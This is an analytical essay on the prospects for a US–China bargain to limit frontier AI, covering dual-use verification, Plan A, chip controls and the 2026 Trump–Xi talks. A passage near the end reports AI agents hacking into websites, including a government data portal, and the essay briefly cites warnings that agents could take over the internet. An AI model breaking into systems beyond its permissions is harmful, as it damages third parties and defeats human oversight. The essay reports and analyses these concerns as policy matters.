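States give up more when they limit a technology that also has civilian uses. An ABM base had no civilian use, so a country that gave one up lost only a weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma of states that want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, which leaves vaccine research legal. That test is hard to apply to a general-purpose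 AI model, because the same training run can improve both medical research and cyber-attacks. Large data centres are as visible as battleships, but a satellite photograph does not show what the computers inside are doing.

The risk of a shared accident may be the most important difference between SDI and AGI. If SDI had failed, the United States would have wasted money without harming the Soviet Union, but an AI accident could cross borders. The Soviets could stop worrying about SDI once they had decoys and faster rockets, but a government has no obvious countermeasure to a disaster in a rival's laboratory. Its e would therefore stay high as long as it believed such a disaster was possible, even if it had little interest in AGI for itself.

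Biological weapons are the closest comparison to AGI, because an outbreak can harm the country that started it. That danger was part of the reason the United States found them unattractive, and it stopped its programme without waiting for the Soviets. A government that believed its own AI programme could end in disaster might also stop without waiting for its rival. It would still need to know whether its rival had stopped, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no way to check whether the Soviets had.

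## Do the United States and China fit the argument?

The argument for a cheap deal requires a convinced state that wants its rival to stop building frontier AI, and a sceptical state that would stop in return for little. In late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government quite fits its role. The Americans who most want a slowdown run AI companies or study AI, and none of them can sign a treaty. President Donald Trump says he wants to win. China's government has given AGI little priority, but Chinese companies sell models nearly as capable as the best American ones, and Beijing would have to include their losses in any compensation it asked for.

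### How much Beijing wants AGI

The case that China is not racing to AGI rests mostly on its government's preference for spreading AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that Beijing increased this effort through its AI+ Initiative after the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western ones.

That essay dates from 2025. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 analysis for the Asia Society, reaches the same view with newer figures. More than 100 million people a day use Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. These figures show that China is good at putting AI into wide use, but they are weaker evidence about whether it wants more capable models,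 since a country can pursue both.

China's handling of chips is better evidence. The United States now lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one tier below its best. Graylin reports that Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy it, and that remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested Nvidia had sold none. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still saw "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. A government that expected a decisive technology within a few years would probably not keep computing power from its own laboratories.

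However, Beijing may be patient. If it expects AGI in fifteen years, it could accept slower progress now to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Its restraint over chips would then reflect a forecast about timing, which it could revise after one impressive model. It might also demand large concessions to give up AGI permanently.

Official statements support neither extreme. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should drive "shared prosperity" and that countries should keep it "secure and controllable". The ministry's summary of the speech includes no AGI target. Xi also called on countries to boost innovation-driven development, but that is too general to show how much Beijing wants more capable models.

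### Chinese companies have their own plans

Some Chinese companies have publicly set more ambitious AI goals than their government has. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud-computing conference that AGI would be only a starting point, and set out a roadmap to superintelligence whose last stage is AI that improves itself.

Alibaba's roadmap also advertises its data centres, but Chinese companies have built strong models. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. He also reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the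 abilities of American models by training on their output. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. Whether or not the accusation is true, Chinese developers are trying hard to stay near the frontier.

A programme like this would probably continue without a deal, so q is high even if officials have little interest in AGI. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as rivals fighting to survive, and says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before its success in January 2025. Paying for Chinese restraint would therefore secure limits that China probably would not adopt otherwise.

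Beijing could probably deliver it, too. Graylin notes that the Chinese state can direct these firms when it thinks national interests are at stake. It already controls their purchases of H200s and has recently pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

Although its government doubts AGI just as much in either case, China could lose far more by halting alone than by halting together with the United States, because its AI companies sell to foreign customers. MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Chinese models launched early in 2026 cost about a tenth as much as American ones of similar ability. If only Chinese companies froze their models, foreign customers would soon leave for better American ones, whereas a freeze in both countries would preserve the Chinese companies' price advantage. In the earlier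 examples, which did not include such companies, a deal that limited only B produced the larger surplus.

### Americans who want to slow down

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), he predicted that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He proposed putting independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating standards among developers, and cooperating internationally. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence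 a thousand times smarter than they are.

These are the convinced and fearful people the argument depends on, but they make odd buyers. Their companies compete with each other and with Chinese ones, so each would benefit commercially if the others slowed down. They also can't offer what Beijing wants most, because only Washington can lift export controls or cut tariffs.

Amodei did not propose offering it either. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he wanted to keep the restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment. Under his plan, China would slow down and stay behind. That may be sound policy for someone who fears both superintelligence and the Chinese government, but it would require more of China than an equal limit would, with no payment to make up the difference.

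### Plan A

The most detailed American proposal for an agreement is Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents it as the best course it can devise for the United States, with a year-by-year story of what would happen until 2040. It does not claim that any of this is likely.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how it would work. In the late 2020s a series of alarming models convinces an American president that AI is out of control. The president proposes joint regulation to China, and the two governments take these steps:

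1. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They locate the existing chips from sales records and from the power that large data centres use. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can watch what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop.
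4. From the early 2030s they let companies train better models, up to a ceiling that rises at the same pace in both countries.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and spend roughly ten years using those systems to learn how to make a superintelligence safe.

The plan assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can. The group calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. This addresses the problem in Gan's model of a pause, where inspectors have less and less time to find a secret programme as the stock of chips grows. But k would be very large, because each country would open nearly all of its AI computing to the other's auditors.

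Plan A expects China to accept because China shares American worries about the speed of change, cannot rule out an existential risk, and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The plan does not rely on China being sceptical. The United States, as the leader, makes the larger sacrifice, and an invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 in total, and in a race the United States would get it 90% of the time and China 10%. The race has a 30% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole prize, compared with 5% under the joint regime.

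| | United States | China | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Joint regime, equal shares | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Joint regime, 70% to the United States | 66.5 | 28.5 | 95 |

The joint regime is worth 25 more than the race, but with equal shares the United States would be 15.5 worse off. It would sign if it feared catastrophe more or if China accepted a smaller share. For example, if a catastrophe also destroyed 100 of what each country already has, the United States would gain 9.5 from the equal split.

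Alexander answers that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. That helps much less if governments care about who is ahead rather than how rich their countries become. The plan tries to address this difficulty by confining AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor, so that neither economy outgrows the other.

The group assumed in its story that the United States would act wisely, while trying to make China behave realistically. The hard part of the plan is therefore getting an American government that fears a catastrophe enough to give up its lead, and the group doesn't explain how ordinary politics would produce one.

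### Is Washington a buyer?

Trump's public position is far from Plan A. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he played down calls for the government to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully.

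Trump softened his position slightly after meeting Xi the same day. He said that at least minimal safeguards would be positive, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. American officials who talk about SI usually mean AI in general, including the kind already in use, so the term is not evidence that the White House expects a system that outperforms all of humanity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought in 2025 that the Trump administration was more sceptical about AGI than Joe Biden's had been, and more interested in keeping American technology dominant around the world.

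If they are right, the two governments may differ less over AGI than the argument assumes. Both want the economic and military benefits of better AI, and neither has shown that it would give up much to prevent superintelligence. A deal was supposed to require little sacrifice because the two governments held different beliefs about AGI, but those beliefs differ at least as much between American laboratory heads and American officials as between Washington and Beijing.

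Washington fears Chinese AI, but a government that expects to stay ahead will not concede much to get its rival to stop. Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyber-attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Suppose Washington puts the harm of losing to China at 100 and the chance of losing at 10%. China's programme then threatens an expected harm of 10. If inspection and the other burdens of an agreement came to 5, Washington would concede at most 5 in return for China stopping. If chip controls reduced the chance of losing to 5%, it would concede nothing.

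The earlier example allowed for chip controls as an alternative to a purchase, but they risk retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting the critical minerals gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The controls may also be working badly. Graylin notes that the gap between the two countries' models shrank while the United States was tightening them. If Washington came to think the controls were working badly, buying restraint would look better to it.

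Graylin himself does not recommend buying it. He compares the situation to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing, while China catches hares by using AI in factories and hospitals. He wants both countries to focus on such practical uses for now and pursue superintelligence together once they know how to manage its risks.

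The comparison fails in an important respect, because the United States might build superintelligence without any help from China. Graylin argues more convincingly that an American lead would not last. America's nuclear monopoly ended after four years, and he expects a lead in software to disappear within weeks or months. An American government that believed this would spend less on the race for its own reasons, without needing to pay China or wait for it to agree.

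The buyer could change. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her post is not party policy, and a ban on American companies alone would mean that the United States stopped without being paid. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Trump has had less room to deliver on his promises since the election. A Chinese official weighing a payment spread over ten years would have to consider whether the next Congress or president would continue it.

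Other governments might also help pay for limits on frontier AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the APEC summit that the lack of global AI governance was an enormous risk and that it was past time to build international frameworks, but he did not offer to fund them.

### What limits Beijing asks for

In his July speech, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has urged faster work on a system for preventing AI security risks. China's influential AI scientists and policy advisers have also asked for cooperation. In 2025, with government support, they launched an association whose proposed framework includes joint work to prevent "substantial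 AI risks".

None of this is a request to cap frontier models, since a laboratory can train a much larger model and still say that people control it. "Controllable" may also have a political meaning, because Chinese models already censor sensitive topics. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in Shanghai in July, is mostly a way to spread the technology. Alongside it, China promised developing countries 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes over five years.

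When Amodei called for a slowdown, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Guo objected to the tone and the rivalry, and the ministry called for open and inclusive development. This is narrower than the opposition to a slowdown that NDTV Profit describes. The state-run newspaper Global Times went further than the ministry, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

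Beijing was responding to a proposal that would have kept China behind, so its answer does not show how it would respond to an equal limit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to the computing power that frontier AI requires. She thinks each country mainly wants to stop the other from choking off its technology. A state with that aim would want the chip controls lifted before it wanted a cap on the other side's models.

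Chips would therefore be the obvious side payment for the United States to offer, but they would also make the deal easier to break, because the more advanced chips China received, the more easily it could restart a frontier programme. Beijing's limits on purchases of the H200 also suggest that it would value older chips less than Washington might hope. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, but he did not ask for any limit on AI in return.

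Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The same inference of weakness led B to raise its price in the earlier bargaining example. If an invitation to talk can prompt this inference, an offer of money to stop building would prompt it more strongly.

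The 2026 incidents gave Beijing a more concrete reason for concern. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and other laboratories then reported similar cases. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that if agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

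Beijing's most visible response to this danger has been to agree to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Official Chinese statements come closest to fear of accidents and cyber-attacks, among the reasons a sceptical state might have for wanting its rival limited. Governments do not always announce their main worry, and a country that is behind has good reason to hide that it wants the leader to stop. Still, a government preoccupied with American superintelligence would probably have welcomed some part of an American executive's call to slow down.

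### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November.

| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a formal dialogue between the two governments | China's foreign ministry confirmed it |
| Washington, September | To exchange views on risks and benefits, meet next by November, and set up a channel for incidents | Both governments published statements |
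| Shenzhen, November | That humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent said so on television |

South China Morning Post (2026) reported the first announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' September statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Beijing kept using its own. The choice of term did not affect anything in the agreement.

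According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said shortly before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the real questions were what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the channel.

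The understanding on military decisions would matter most if both armed forces kept to it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Keeping a person in charge could therefore mean giving up some speed. But neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent limited the understanding to "major" military actions, and each side can interpret "major" as it likes.

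Three days before that meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies based in the United States, and took effect on the day the leaders met. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but did not mention chips.

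### A trade or a shared interest?

The agreements of 2026 do not look like a trade on unequal valuations. In such a trade, one side would give up something it cared little about, the other would compensate it, and their obligations would probably differ. The United States and China instead accepted the same obligations, and neither compensated the other. No laboratory in either country has to train a smaller model because of the agreements.

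The talks look much more like the narrow bargain in the earlier example, in which both sides gave up little by sharing warnings and neither needed payment. A channel for reporting runaway agents is useful both to a government that expects superintelligence in three years and to one that thinks it is a fantasy, because the agents already exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to hold these talks. That confidence also makes him less willing to pay for limits.

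The two governments trade on their differences in other areas. They have agreed to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and China has promised to buy American farm products. On rare earths, critical minerals and chips, each side has something the other badly wants. Sebenius's work on adding issues suggests that including limits on AI in the bargaining could in principle create a surplus. It could also let a quarrel over chips wreck the talks on incidents. So far the negotiators seem to have kept the subjects apart, and Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

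The exchange on testing could also help the two governments reach a contingent agreement later, even if their forecasts differ. Such an agreement needs tests that both sides trust, and American and Chinese officials who had compared their methods for a few years would be better placed to agree on a trigger. But one government would still have to want the agreement enough to offer something in return.

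Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reports in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The unfinished business from Shenzhen is mainly about trade. The two sides still have to complete the tariff cuts and decide what happens when their truce runs out on 10 January 2027.
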